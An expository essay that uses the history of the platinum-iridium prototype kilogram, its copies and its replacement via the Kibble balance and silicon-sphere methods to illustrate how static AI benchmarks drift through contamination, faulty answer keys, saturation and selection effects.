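# The drift of the prototype kilogram and the retirement of static AI benchmarks

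## Reference standards, benchmarks and the problem of detecting drift

A reference standard is something people measure other things against. From 1889 until 20 May 2019, the world's standard for mass was a cylinder of platinum and iridium in a vault outside Paris, the International Prototype of the Kilogram (the prototype). Whatever mass the cylinder had was one kilogram. Over a century, the masses of the prototype and its copies diverged by tens of micrograms (a microgram, µg, is a billionth of a kilogram). Metrologists, who study measurement, spent decades developing independent ways to produce a kilogram before governments agreed to replace the cylinder.

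AI research also has reference standards in the form of static benchmarks, which are fixed, published sets of test questions. Researchers score models on them to compare the models with one another and with those from earlier years. A benchmark becomes less useful when its questions leak into training data or the best models can answer nearly all of them correctly. Someone then has to decide whether to stop using it and how closely a replacement should agree with it first. Metrologists faced the same decision about the kilogram and left a detailed record of how they made it.

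### The prototype, its copies and the working standards

The prototype is a cylinder about 39 mm high and 39 mm across, made of nine parts platinum to one part iridium. Davis (2003), in *The SI unit of mass*, describes how it was chosen. Around 1880, measurers at the Paris Observatory compared three new cylinders with the older French standard, the platinum Kilogramme des Archives. The third cylinder matched the old standard after a correction of about 2.7 milligrams for the buoyancy of air, so it became the prototype. Makers then produced 40 more cylinders, each within a milligram of the prototype. About 30 of these, known as the national prototypes, were distributed by lot to the countries that had signed the Metre Convention, the 1875 treaty behind the metric system.

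The official copies stayed in the same vault as the prototype. There were two at first. *International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK)*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), gives the later number as six, after one replacement and four additions. The BIPM looks after all of them. The copies have the same alloy and shape as the prototype and are kept in the same air so that they can be compared with it. Opening the vault takes three keys, each held by a different office.

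Handling scratches and dirties a cylinder, so the BIPM does its everyday calibrations with another group, the working standards. In the early 1980s the prototype had not left its strongbox since 1946. Davis (1985), in *Recalibration of the U.S. National Prototype Kilogram*, describes the chain of comparisons used in its place: the BIPM had compared two working standards with a better-protected cylinder in 1983, that cylinder with two official copies in 1965, and those copies with the prototype in 1946. A country that sent its national prototype to Paris in 1984 therefore received a value that depended on a 38-year-old weighing of the prototype. The kilogram as given by the working standards between comparisons with the prototype is called the as-maintained mass unit, and it can differ from the real kilogram for a long time before anyone notices.

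### Who decides what

In law, the name BIPM covers the whole organisation, but in practice people use it for the laboratory and its staff. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) directs the laboratory and answers to the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), where each member state has one vote. According to a compendium of the BIPM's own rules (BIPM, 2018), the CIPM has 18 members, all of different nationalities, and none of them represents a government. The CGPM elects them, and only the CGPM can change the definition of a unit. It has usually met every four years.

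The technical argument happens at a lower level, in the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), which the CIPM set up in 1980. Its members are mostly national measurement institutes with a record in the field. The CCM cannot redefine units, but it can make recommendations. *Foundation for the redefinition of the kilogram* (Richard et al., 2016) describes how, from 2005, the CCM regularly sent the CIPM conditions that experiments should meet before the prototype was retired.

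Washing is a smaller example of how the bodies work together. Before a worldwide comparison that began in 1988, BIPM staff found that a clean cylinder typically gained 1 or 2 µg of dirt a month for several months, then about a tenth of that. They proposed washing every national prototype that came in. A working group of the CCM agreed, and the CIPM approved. The CIPM also ruled that the definition refers to the prototype just after cleaning and washing by the BIPM's method, which kept the kilogram from growing slightly each month as the prototype gathered dirt.

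### A standard that could not be wrong

The prototype's mass could not be wrong in the way a bathroom scale's reading can, because that mass defined the kilogram. In Davis's equations, it is exactly 1 kg on the day of the prototype's first calibration and on every later date. If a technician had chipped a milligram off the prototype, its mass would still have been one kilogram, but the mass in kilograms of every other object, including the six official copies, would have risen by one part in a million. The ampere, the mole and the candela, whose definitions depended on the kilogram, would have shifted as well.

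So a change in the prototype could show only as a change in everything else. What a balance measures is a difference,

d = m(copy) − m(prototype),

and the change in d over the years is the copy's change minus the prototype's change. If both have lost the same amount, the two losses cancel.

In this invented example, the masses of three cylinders are given in micrograms above or below an ideal, unchanging kilogram, which nobody at the time could use for comparison.

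| | At the start | All three lose 30 µg | All lose 30 µg, the prototype 50 µg more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype | 0 | −30 | −80 |
| Copy A | +100 | +70 | +70 |
| Copy B | −40 | −70 | −70 |
| d for copy A | +100 | +100 | +150 |
| d for copy B | −40 | −40 | +10 |

In the middle column the weighings match those at the start, so a metrologist would report no change. (The unit in which d is expressed has also shrunk, but the effect on a difference of 100 µg is far too small to measure.) In the last column both copies appear to have gained 50 µg. The weighings show the prototype's extra loss but not the 30 µg that all the cylinders lost. They also don't establish that the prototype changed, since two copies that each gained 50 µg beside a stable prototype would give the same d. Attributing the change to the prototype relies on the judgement that one cylinder is more likely to have changed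 than two by equal amounts, and that judgement is weaker if the copies share an alloy and a history. More copies make it easier to spot a cylinder that has drifted differently from the rest, but they don't help detect a drift common to all.

The United States faced this ambiguity with its national standard, K20, and the cylinder used to check it, K4. K20 was 36 µg heavier than K4 in 1889 and 84 µg heavier in 1984, after cleaning. The wider gap proved that at least one cylinder had changed, but not how much each had contributed. The calibration in Paris, which Davis reports, put K20 17 µg above its 1889 value and K4 31 µg below. These figures are still relative to the prototype, through the chain of weighings described above.

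Common drift also happened in practice. The Kilogramme des Archives, carefully matched around 1880, was found in 1939 to have lost some 430 µg in 58 years, and other platinum weights of similar manufacture lost mass too. Comparing such weights with one another would have shown only the differences between their rates of loss. Comparison with weights of the newer alloy revealed the loss they shared. *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2020) describes a similar problem among the BIPM's twelve working standards. Between 2014 and 2018 the BIPM did not wash the nine it uses more often, so comparisons among them could not reveal any dirt they gathered at the same rate. In 2019 it washed the other three, which it reserves for exceptional use, and weighed the nine against them. The nine had gained about 9 µg, with an uncertainty of about 4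 µg.

The prototype and all its copies could not be checked as a group against a cleaned outside standard, because none existed. In 2003, Davis could say only that no one had yet observed the whole group drifting relative to the constants of physics, but that such a drift could not be ruled out.

### Standard uncertainty and the chi-squared test

Whether two results disagree depends on how far off each might be. Metrologists express this as a standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the possible error. If errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies within one standard uncertainty of the result about 68% of the time and within two about 95% of the time. When sources of error are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squared uncertainties, so 6 µg and 10 µg combine to √(6² + 10²), or about 11.7 µg.

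With several results, the chi-squared test asks whether they scatter more than their uncertainties allow. First take an average in which each result x counts in proportion to 1/u², where u is its standard uncertainty. Then divide each result's distance from that average by u, square it, and add up:

χ² = Σ ((x − average) / u)².

Stock and Davidson give three determinations of the kilogram as offsets from the BIPM's as-maintained mass unit: 0.0 µg with an uncertainty of 11.7 µg, +12.4 µg with 11.4 µg, and −18.8 µg with 7.5 µg. The weighted average is −7.3 µg. Dividing each determination's deviation from that average by its uncertainty and squaring the result gives about 0.4, 3.0 and 2.4, for a χ² of about 5.7.

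Three results minus one fitted average leave two degrees of freedom, for which chance alone would push χ² above 5.99 only one time in twenty. The results fall just below that cutoff. But they fail a stricter rule that Stock and Davidson also apply, under which χ² should not exceed its expected value plus one standard deviation, here 2 + √4 = 4. The cutoff should therefore be chosen before the results are known. Laboratories that overstate their uncertainties also pass more easily, and the test cannot detect an error common to all the results, which leaves χ² unchanged for the same reason that a common loss leaves d unchanged.

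### Scores, sampling error and saturation

The score on a static benchmark is usually the share of questions that a model gets right. Some benchmarks are large and some are not: MATH, a test of mathematical reasoning, has 5,000 questions, while HumanEval, a test of programming in Python, has 164. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited pool of similar ones. The quantity of interest is the model's average over the whole pool, which one can call its ability at that kind of task. The score is an estimate of it, and for questions marked right or wrong its standard error is

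√(p(1 − p)/n),

with p the score and n the number of questions. For 80% on 500 questions this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far on each side, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Two models tested on separate sets of 500 would have to differ by about 5 points before the gap was convincing at that level. If both answer the same questions, comparing them question by question usually brings the threshold down, because they tend to find the same ones hard.

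The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Published error bars that ignore such grouping are too narrow.

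A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models. For example, two models that score 97% and 98% on 500 questions differ by five questions, or one point. If their results are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is also about one point. Both scores may be correct, but a better model has very few questions left to get right.

### What drift means for a benchmark

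A static benchmark can drift even though its questions, unlike the mass of a metal cylinder, do not change. The relation between score and ability changes instead, so a score of 80% comes to indicate less skill, or a different skill, than it did when the test was new.

This can happen most obviously through contamination, when test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. If a model that would get 70% of fresh questions right has memorised the answers to 150 of the 500, it gets all of those and 70% of the other 350, for a score of 79%. The formula still gives a standard error of 1.8 points, and the interval around 79% is well above 70%. The standard error accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. Once a model has been trained on some of the questions, the test no longer represents the pool, and adding more leaked questions would narrow the interval without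 bringing it closer to 70%.

The parallel with the kilogram is closest here. A leaderboard ranks models by their differences, much as the BIPM compared cylinders. If every developer's training data held the same 150 answers, models of 70% and 80% ability would score 79% and 86%. The order would be right, but the gap would shrink from 10 points to 7, and nothing in the table would show that both scores were too high. Detecting the error would require questions that were not in the training data, which would serve the same purpose as the washed cylinders of 2019. The plainest limit of the parallel is that nobody ever defined ability as a score on one test, so a benchmark can be wrong in a way that the prototype, which defined the kilogram, could not.

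Faulty items distort scores more slowly, as models improve. Suppose ten of the 500 answers in the key are wrong. A model that can solve half the questions loses about one percentage point to them, which hardly matters. A flawless model loses two points and scores 98%, with every recorded error caused by the key. It could score higher only by reproducing the key's mistakes, which would be better evidence of exposure to the test than of skill. Answers can also become outdated when the facts they depend on change.

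Selection can shift the relation between score and ability even if no question leaks and the answer key is correct. When a developer trains ten versions of a model, tests them all and publishes the best score, that score is partly luck. If the ten had equal ability and independent errors of 1.8 points, the best score would on average be nearly 3 points too high. Versions of one model share many of their errors, so the inflation from a single round is probably smaller, but it can grow if developers keep using the same test to choose versions.

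## The prototype kilogram compared with its copies, 1889 to 2014

The Metre Convention made the BIPM responsible for periodically comparing the national prototypes with the prototype and its official copies. There have been three of these comparisons, called periodic verifications, and the prototype itself was used only in the second and third. It was used again in 2014, when the BIPM was preparing to replace it. Metrologists know its mass relative to other cylinders only from those occasions and from the first weighings in the 1880s.

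### The first two verifications

The first verification ran from 1899 to 1911, and the prototype stayed in its vault throughout. According to Davis, the BIPM instead used the average of several cylinders whose 1889 values still agreed with one another as its reference. The verification eventually covered 25 numbered cylinders. One was so damaged that it was off by more than a milligram. Of the others, only two had changed by as much as 50 µg, the smallest change for which the BIPM would issue a new certificate. From results like these, Charles Guillaume of the BIPM later extrapolated that the kilogram would be stable to one part in a hundred million, or 10 µg, for 10,000 years.

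The verification couldn't support that. The drift that later worried people was about 50 µg over a century, so a threshold of 50 µg after ten or twenty years would have missed it. And since nobody had weighed the prototype, the results couldn't have shown a change in it.

In 1939 the BIPM began comparing the prototype with its six official copies. The results first suggested that the prototype might have lost some tens of micrograms since 1889. War interrupted the work, but the staff had already seen that they needed a repeatable way to clean the cylinders, and they developed one during the war. They rubbed the cylinder with a chamois leather soaked in solvent and then washed it with steam. In 1946 they cleaned and washed the prototype and all the copies and compared them again, but they did not determine how much mass the washing had removed.

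After washing, the prototype's loss was less clear. A. Bonhoure, who reported the work, still thought a loss was possible and wondered whether storage had made the prototype age differently. It was kept under three glass bells, while the copies had two, and it was at first stored in the vault under a partial vacuum. The national prototypes were verified over the next few years. Four of those from 1889 seemed to have gained more than 30 µg for no apparent reason. The certificates and reports give no uncertainties, so it is hard to say how reliable the figures from this verification are.

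### The third verification

G. Girard, who had done the calculations for the second verification, carried out the third from autumn 1988 to autumn 1992. His full report is in the BIPM's *Comité consultatif pour la masse et les grandeurs apparentées* (1993), the record of the CCM meeting that reviewed the results. All 34 countries that owned a platinum-iridium prototype sent their national one. Girard added five new cylinders and No. 34, which belonged to the Academy of Sciences in Paris and had sat unused in its travelling case since 1961. He divided the 40 cylinders into four groups of ten.

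Most of the weighings took place on a balance called NBS-2, a gift from the US National Bureau of Standards. It had a single pan, so the operator weighed each cylinder in turn against a fixed counterweight and used the difference between two readings to find the difference between two cylinders. Partway through, the operator added a rider of about 3 mg to find how much mass one division of the scale represented. A carousel inside the airtight case held six cylinders. Around 1982 BIPM staff had found that the order of the comparisons could shift the result, so they weighed every pair in both orders, A then B and B then A, and averaged the results.

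Air buoyancy also needed a correction, because a bulkier cylinder displaces more air and seems lighter. The cylinders differed in volume by at most about 0.12 cm³. With air at roughly 1.2 mg per cm³, ignoring buoyancy could have caused an error of about 140 µg, nearly three times the drift in question. Knowing the air's density to one part in a thousand reduces that error to less than 0.2 µg, and Girard's instruments measured the density more accurately than that.

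Before the verification, BIPM staff studied how much dirt the prototype and its official copies had gathered. In the autumn of 1988 they washed the cylinders twice, weighing them before and after against two working standards, Nos. 9 and 31, which they left unwashed throughout. Nobody had washed the prototype since 1946, and it had gathered about 60 µg of dirt, or about 1.5 µg a year. The copies had gathered between 0.6 and 1.3 µg a year. The dirt on the prototype therefore weighed as much as the drift the verification was supposed to measure, and the rates differed even among cylinders from the same safe.

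For the first 120 days after washing, the prototype gained 0.0368 µg of dirt a day. Girard used that rate to correct later weighings to the freshly washed state that defined the kilogram.

To spare the prototype, Girard weighed it only three times, in 1989, 1991 and 1992. He used two official copies, No. 8(41) and No. 32, in its place to calibrate the national prototypes. (An engraver had marked No. 8 as 41 by mistake.) The two copies lost a significant amount of mass over the three years, which weakened the calibrations because they depended on knowing the copies' masses.

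Girard tried several models on the complete set of weighings. The most satisfactory one assumed that each of the two copies lost mass in proportion to its use and that the other cylinders were stable. He left out working standard No. 67, which was unstable under every model. He admitted that the model was perhaps not exact. He calculated the average mass of the two copies in two ways, and the results differed with a standard deviation of 2.3 µg, which became the standard uncertainty of every national prototype. The scatter of the weighings alone would have given about 0.5 µg, so nearly all the uncertainty came from wear on the two copies.

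### How far the copies had moved

These are the masses of the official copies, in micrograms above or below the prototype, which counts as exactly 1 kg each time.

| Official copy | 1889 | 1946 | 1989–92 | Change since first value shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 | +127 | +98 | +135 | +8 |
| No. 7 | −530 | −499 | −481 | +49 |
| No. 8(41) | +260 | +300 | +321 | +61 |
| No. 32 | +70 | +107 | +139 | +69 |
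| No. 43 | | +306 | +330 | +24 |
| No. 47 | | +405 | +403 | −2 |

The four copies with a value from 1889 had gained 47 µg on average relative to the prototype, which is the source of the usual figure of about 50 µg in a century. The gains varied widely: No. 32 gained 69 µg and K1 only 8. K1 had lost 29 µg by 1946 and then gained 37. Its net change over the century was the smallest, and it is the only one of the six to have been an official copy, kept in the prototype's vault, since 1889. The other original copy fell and left service in 1925, and the remaining five joined between 1905 and 1939.

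The well-kept national prototypes from the first batch also gained mass, by 0.25 µg a year on average, or about 25 µg in a century, half the figure for the official copies. Japan's had gained 7 µg, Mexico's 5 and Sweden's 2, while France's had lost 2 and Britain's 17. Switzerland's had gained 59. Finland's had gained 132, most of it since 1948, and Girard could only call its behaviour peculiar. Prototypes first compared in the second verification were gaining faster, at about 0.9 µg a year. Girard excluded three that had been damaged in accidents, including one that had lost 665 µg, which Japan had passed to South Korea in 1958.

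No. 34 is the clearest single case because nobody had used it for three decades. Relative to the prototype, it weighed 5 µg less in 1950 than in 1889, and then 27 µg more in 1992 than in 1950. Girard considered the later gain, which handling can't explain, significant and certain.

The certificates of 1889 imply a standard uncertainty of about 3 µg, but Davis points out that this covers only the scatter of the weighings, and metrologists of the time generally left out other sources of error. When someone at the 1993 meeting asked about recalculating the old data, he said that he had checked some of the calculations and found no mistakes. Such a check could not reveal contamination on a cylinder's surface. Davis still concludes that the trend is suspicious, because 22 of the 27 other cylinders with earlier values had also gained mass.

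### Did the prototype lose 50 micrograms?

The third verification established that most of the copies had become heavier relative to the prototype, by very different amounts. People often say that the prototype has lost 50 µg, but nobody knows whether it has. At the CCM meeting, the committee's former president, A. Bray, asked Girard what could explain the changes. According to the BIPM minutes, Girard replied that the changes were relative and that the absolute changes were unknown.

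If the prototype alone had lost 50 µg, every stable copy would appear to have gained 50 µg, and the results don't show this. For a 50 µg loss to fit, K1 and the national prototypes of Japan, Mexico, France and Sweden would each have had to lose about 40 to 50 µg as well, cancelling the prototype's loss in the comparisons. This is possible, since cylinders wear with use, but it removes most of the simplicity of attributing the drift to one cylinder rather than dozens. The results fit equally well with a smaller loss from the prototype combined with gains and losses elsewhere, or with no loss from the prototype at all.

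The CIPM took the same view in its 1993 recommendation, *Monitoring the stability of the international prototype of the kilogram*, which refers to "the fundamental impossibility of drawing definite conclusions" about the long-term stability of the prototype and its copies. The CIPM asked laboratories to develop independent ways of monitoring the prototype and, in due course, to make possible a definition based on fundamental or atomic constants. The Planck-constant experiments eventually made such a definition possible.

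### Mercury, hydrocarbons, gas, wear and cleaning

In 1993 the CCM's members considered several possible causes of the drift, and some presented experiments at the meeting. A change in the mass of platinum-iridium can explain the drift only if it affects the prototype and the copies by different amounts.

Mercury vapour was one possible cause of the drift. Britain's National Physical Laboratory cleaned foils of the prototype alloy with a beam of argon ions, took them to four laboratories and left them in the air for nineteen days. Mercury settled on the metal, with a layer of carbon and oxygen above it. The laboratory calculated that a whole cylinder would have gained 9 µg of carbon and oxygen at any of the sites, but 1 to 14 µg of mercury depending on the site. Neither hot water nor a chamois with solvent removed the mercury. Mercury is an attractive explanation because the gain would be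 permanent and would vary from place to place. The air contained far less mercury than safety limits allow, and the source could have been broken thermometers or fungicides.

However, Japan's National Research Laboratory of Metrology followed cleaned samples for several months and saw no mercury return. Its samples had mercury on them when they were delivered, which it attributed to the oil used in cutting them. C. R. Tilford, from the American standards institute, thought mercury concentrations must differ greatly between laboratories, which would reconcile the two results. He asked whether the prototype and K1 might have been exposed to mercury. T. J. Quinn, the BIPM's director, said it was impossible to know.

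Some of the dirt is hydrocarbons from ordinary air, which the Japanese group identified from the chemical bonds of the carbon on its samples. Steam washing of the kind used at the BIPM left about two-thirds of the carbon in place, and the group estimated that a washed cylinder would still carry 37 µg of contaminants, against 24 µg after ultrasonic cleaning in a solvent. The 37 µg is close to the size of the drift, and if this deposit built up differently on different cylinders, it could produce a gain that washing would not reveal. The cleaner surfaces also picked up new dirt faster, 16 µg in six months compared with 4.3 µg, so a better wash did not give a steadier mass. But the measurements were on samples cut recently from the alloy, and they don't explain why the prototype should have collected less than its copies over a century.

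Escaping gas would instead make the prototype lighter. Platinum-iridium holds gas from when it was molten. M. Plassa's group in Turin heated pieces of commercial alloy in a vacuum and found up to 5 mg of gas per kilogram, mostly hydrogen, carbon monoxide and water. That is a hundred times the drift. Tilford noted that K1 was made at the same time as the prototype and that its mass had hardly changed relative to the prototype's, while later cylinders were made by a different method. Perhaps the oldest cylinders held more gas and were still losing it. The faster relative gain of the younger national prototypes also fits this idea. However, Plassa's pieces released gas from their interior at 800 °C but only from their surface at 500 °C. When Quinn asked what this implied for a cylinder at room temperature, Plassa could not make a reasonable assumption.

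K1 doesn't show which explanation is right either. It was made at the same time as the prototype and has the same storage history, so both explanations predict the same result for it.

Wear is the best documented of the causes, because Girard observed it in No. 8(41) and No. 32. It removes mass from cylinders in use. The prototype was among the least used in the world, so wear should have made most national prototypes lighter relative to it. The verification found that most had instead become heavier relative to it, and wear may well have hidden part of a larger gain.

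The remaining possible cause is cleaning. If washing removed metal, each wash should reduce the mass further, but washes after the second have no measurable effect. The Japanese group found that steam oxidised a little iridium without dissolving it. Washing may instead have removed a deposit that was already on the prototype in 1889. Davis recounts that workers in the early 1880s weighed the future prototype in water a second time to check its density, and its mass then appeared to have risen by about 40 µg. Several cleaning methods failed to reduce it before washing with ethanol and water vapours succeeded. A deposit of that size could therefore resist ordinary cleaning. If part of such a deposit remained on the prototype in 1889 and came off in 1946, the prototype would have lost mass without losing any metal. No weighing from before the 1946 wash can confirm this or rule it out.

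Ten years after the meeting, Davis still knew of no plausible mechanism by which the copies would steadily gain mass or the prototype would lose it. The laboratories had shown that several processes had large enough effects to matter, but there were few records of what had happened to each cylinder's surface. The 2014 comparison no longer showed the drift, which made it even harder to explain.

### The 2014 calibrations

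The prototype went back into its safe in 1992 and stayed there for more than twenty years. As plans to replace it advanced, the CCM wanted to tie the experiments supporting the new definition to the prototype as directly as possible. The BIPM called the resulting campaign the Extraordinary Calibrations. Its first phase, from December 2013 to November 2014, involved only cylinders at the BIPM and No. 34 from the Academy of Sciences.

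Staff weighed the cylinders on an automatic comparator that held six at a time. They measured the difference between every pair in the set by alternating the two cylinders seven times, then repeated the whole series. They then moved the cylinders round by one position and did it all again. Every set included two working standards, Nos. 650 and 91, which were left unwashed, to link the sets. A least-squares calculation found the masses that best fitted the 840 measured differences, taking the prototype's mass after its second wash as exactly 1 kg. Repeated weighings agreed to within about 0.4 µg.

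Washing removed 16.8 µg from the prototype and between 13 and 17 µg from each of its six official copies. The average loss across all seven cylinders was 15 µg, with a standard deviation of 2 µg. The losses were far more uniform than in 1988, when the prototype had gone 42 years without a wash and the copies had followed different schedules. This time, all seven had last been washed in 1992. Staff washed two of the copies a third time, which changed their masses by less than half a microgram.

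After washing, the copies had almost the same masses relative to the prototype as in the third verification. No. 8(41) and No. 43 had not changed, K1 had lost 1 µg, No. 47 had lost 2 µg, No. 7 had gained 3 µg and No. 32 had lost 6 µg. The average change was a loss of 1 µg, and the uncertainty of the comparison was about 3 µg. If the copies had continued to gain 50 µg a century, they would have been about 10 µg heavier. No. 34, which had spent the time unused in a different building in Paris, was also within 1 µg of its earlier value.

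The gap that had opened by 1989 was still there in 2014, but it had stopped growing, which counts against any cause that works at a steady rate. Gas could leak out more slowly as a cylinder ages, but the younger copies, Nos. 43 and 47, had also stopped changing in mass relative to the prototype. Part of the older drift may have come from the state of the surfaces in 1889 and 1946 rather than from a slow process in between. The period from 1992 to 2014 is the first with modern balances and measured washing at both ends, but it is short, and the prototype and its copies hardly left their safe during those years. An equal change in all of them remains possible.

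### The 35-microgram offset

By 2014 every working standard had lost mass relative to the prototype since its previous calibration against it. No. 25 had lost 18 µg and No. 73 had lost 33 µg, although the BIPM reserved both for special use. As a result, the as-maintained mass unit differed from the prototype by 35 µg, and its users had been getting values that were too high. Just before the campaign, the BIPM would have certified a cylinder of exactly 1 kg as 1 kg plus 35 µg.

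Without access to the prototype, the BIPM regularly compared the working standards with one another, judged which had been the most stable, and used those to correct the ones that had moved furthest from the group's average. It therefore missed a loss that all the standards shared. The BIPM had raised its stated uncertainty from 2.3 µg in 1992 to 7 µg in 2013 to allow for some undetected change, but the offset was five times the 2013 figure.

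By 2003 the BIPM had recalibrated 18 of the national prototypes from the third verification and washed seven of them. According to Davis, the median of those seven was only 1 µg above its previous value. If the as-maintained unit had already been 35 µg off, these seven should have appeared about 35 µg heavier, unless they had lost as much mass themselves. The sample is small and the results vary considerably, but they suggest that most of the offset developed later.

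The working standards probably lost mass through use. The main difference between the two groups is that the working standards spent those years going on and off balances, while the prototype and its copies sat in the safe. Dirt would have made the working standards heavier, and washing can't be the reason, because the prototype and its copies were washed the same way and kept their relative masses. No. 34, which was used as little as the official copies but kept in different air, agreed with them to 1 µg. This is evidence against the alternative that the working standards stayed the same and the seven cylinders in the safe all gained mass from something in the vault. Girard had already seen two cylinders lose mass as a function of use, on a different balance, when they served as everyday references for three years.

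Spread over the base of a cylinder 39 mm across, 35 µg of platinum-iridium would form a layer about 1.4 nanometres thick, or some six atoms. Repeated weighing on automatic comparators can rub this much metal off. One full set of measurements in 2014 put each of the six cylinders on the balance about 70 times. More repetitions reduce the random error of a comparison, but each one adds a little to the wear.

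The BIPM corrected its working standards by recalibrating them all against the prototype. Correcting past certificates was harder because the error had grown over time, so a cylinder calibrated in 1995 needed a different correction from one calibrated in 2013. The BIPM therefore used its records to reconstruct how the as-maintained unit had changed between 1992 and 2014.

### Limiting how often each standard is used

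After the campaign, the BIPM also changed how it uses its twelve platinum-iridium working standards. A later BIPM report on the maintenance of the mass unit describes three levels of use. Three cylinders are for exceptional use, only once every five years. Three more are for limited use, and the remaining six are for routine use.

Cylinders at different levels should now wear at different rates, so a loss caused by use will appear as a growing difference between the levels. The BIPM can then use the values of the less used cylinders to correct those of the more heavily used ones. Staff wash the three exceptional-use cylinders before each comparison to return them to their 2014 mass. This assumes that washing removes the dirt and that five years without use prevents wear. The results for the official copies between 1992 and 2014 support both assumptions.

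A standard reserved for exceptional use stays trustworthy because people seldom use it, so the BIPM can't consult it whenever there is a doubt. Benchmark questions kept unpublished have the same limitation. Between comparisons, the BIPM has to rely on the cylinders that wear faster. It has used the exceptional-use standards twice so far, in 2019 and 2024. The role of these standards grew after the prototype lost its status, when the working standards became a link between the new realisations of the kilogram.

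## The two independent methods and the conditions for replacing the prototype

To detect a change that all the cylinders shared, laboratories needed to determine mass from something that doesn't wear or gather dirt. The two methods that became accurate enough were the Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, and the X-ray crystal density (XRCD) method, which counts the atoms in a silicon sphere. Both connect mass to the Planck constant, h, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Until 2019, laboratories used these methods to measure h, starting from masses calibrated against the prototype. Now h has a fixed value, and they use the same experiments to determine mass from it.

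### The Kibble balance

Bryan Kibble, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, proposed the balance in 1975 as an improvement on the ampere balance. The ampere balance set the weight of a known mass against the force on a coil carrying a current. *Progress on accurate measurement of the Planck constant* (2014) gives its typical uncertainty as about one part in 100,000, or 10 mg in a kilogram. The force on the coil depends on the strength of the magnetic field, B, and the length of wire in it, L, which are both hard to measure accurately. Kibble proposed using the same coil and magnet in a second way, so that B and L would cancel.

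In the first part of the experiment, the weighing mode, the operator adjusts the current I in the coil until the magnetic force equals the weight of the object:

mg = BLI,

where m is the object's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity at that spot. In the second part, the velocity mode, the operator disconnects the current and moves the coil through the field at a speed v. This induces a voltage U:

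U = BLv.

The first equation gives BL = mg/I and the second gives BL = U/v. Setting them equal gives

m = UI/(gv).

If BL is 500 newtons per ampere, balancing a kilogram takes a current of about 19.6 milliamperes, and moving the coil at 2 mm a second induces 1 volt.

The same result can be written mgv = UI, with mechanical power on the left and electrical power on the right. *A LEGO Watt Balance* (2014) calls this power "virtual" because the current and the voltage come from different parts of the experiment. No current flows while the coil is moving, so the equation does not include the heat that a real motor would lose in its wires.

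The Planck constant comes in through the electrical measurements. When microwaves of frequency f shine on a thin barrier between two superconductors, the voltage across it is a whole number n times fh/2e, where e is the charge of an electron. This is the Josephson effect. In the quantum Hall effect, a very thin conductor in a strong magnetic field has a resistance that is a simple fraction of h/e². The operator measures U against a Josephson voltage. To measure I, the operator sends it through a resistor whose resistance is a known multiple, η, of h/e², and measures the voltage across that resistor in the same way:

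U = n₁f₁h/2e

I = (n₂f₂h/2e) / (ηh/e²) = n₂f₂e/2η.

When U and I are multiplied, the electron's charge cancels but one h remains:

m = h × n₁n₂f₁f₂ / (4ηgv).

Everything on the right except h is a whole number, a ratio, or something that one can measure with a clock and a laser.

*The irony of the magnet system for Kibble balances* (2021) stresses that the derivation works only if BL is the same in both modes. A difference of one part in a hundred million puts the mass off by 10 µg, and the current in the weighing mode can itself disturb the magnet. *Measurement of the Planck constant* (2017) explains that operators at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) record the current with the mass on the balance and again with it off, then subtract one from the other to remove the effect of the counterweight. They also need the local value of g. *A Better Definition of the Kilogram*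 (Hill, Fox and Miller, 2010) describes an earlier NIST balance that was two storeys high and had a staff of three to five scientists and some twenty possible sources of error. Distant earthquakes, tides and motors in nearby offices had disturbed its measurements.

### Counting the atoms in a silicon sphere

A crystal repeats the same arrangement of atoms in every direction. In silicon the repeating unit is a cube with side a, about 0.543 nanometres, which holds eight atoms. A perfect crystal of volume V therefore contains

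N = 8V/a³

atoms. *An accurate determination of the Avogadro constant by counting the atoms* (2010) likens crystal growth to an amplifier, since the regular stacking lets researchers measure the spacing of atoms on a large object instead of counting atoms singly.

Opticians shape the crystal into a sphere, whose volume follows from its diameter. *Precision measurements of the Planck and Avogadro constants* (2013) describes two such spheres, each with a mass of about 1 kg and a diameter of 93.7 mm. Each sphere has a volume of about 431 cm³ and holds about 2.15 × 10²⁵ atoms. Researchers measured the diameters by the interference of light and found the lattice parameter *a* with an X-ray interferometer made of three slabs of the crystal. Because the volume depends on the cube of the diameter, determining the volume to one part in a hundred million requires measuring the diameter to within about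 0.3 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom.

Real spheres aren't perfect crystals. A thin layer of oxide forms on silicon in air, and some places in the crystal are empty or hold carbon, oxygen or boron atoms instead of silicon. The researchers measured all of these and corrected the mass for them. Natural silicon is also a mixture of three isotopes, so the average mass of an atom depends on their proportions. Results from natural silicon had disagreed with the Kibble balances by about one part in a million. The researchers then repeated the work with silicon that was almost entirely silicon-28, whose average atomic mass they could determine much more accurately. Each sphere cost about $3.2 million, according to Hill and colleagues.

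Multiplying N by the mass of one atom gives the mass of the sphere, and physicists get the mass of the atom from h in two steps. They know the ratio of a silicon atom's mass to an electron's mass very accurately. They can work out the electron's mass from the Rydberg constant, R∞, which describes the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

mₑ = 2hR∞/(cα²).

Here c is the speed of light and α, the fine-structure constant, is a pure number that expresses the strength of the electromagnetic force. Leaving out the corrections for the oxide and the flaws, the mass of the sphere is

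m = (8V/a³) × (m_Si/mₑ) × 2hR∞/(cα²).

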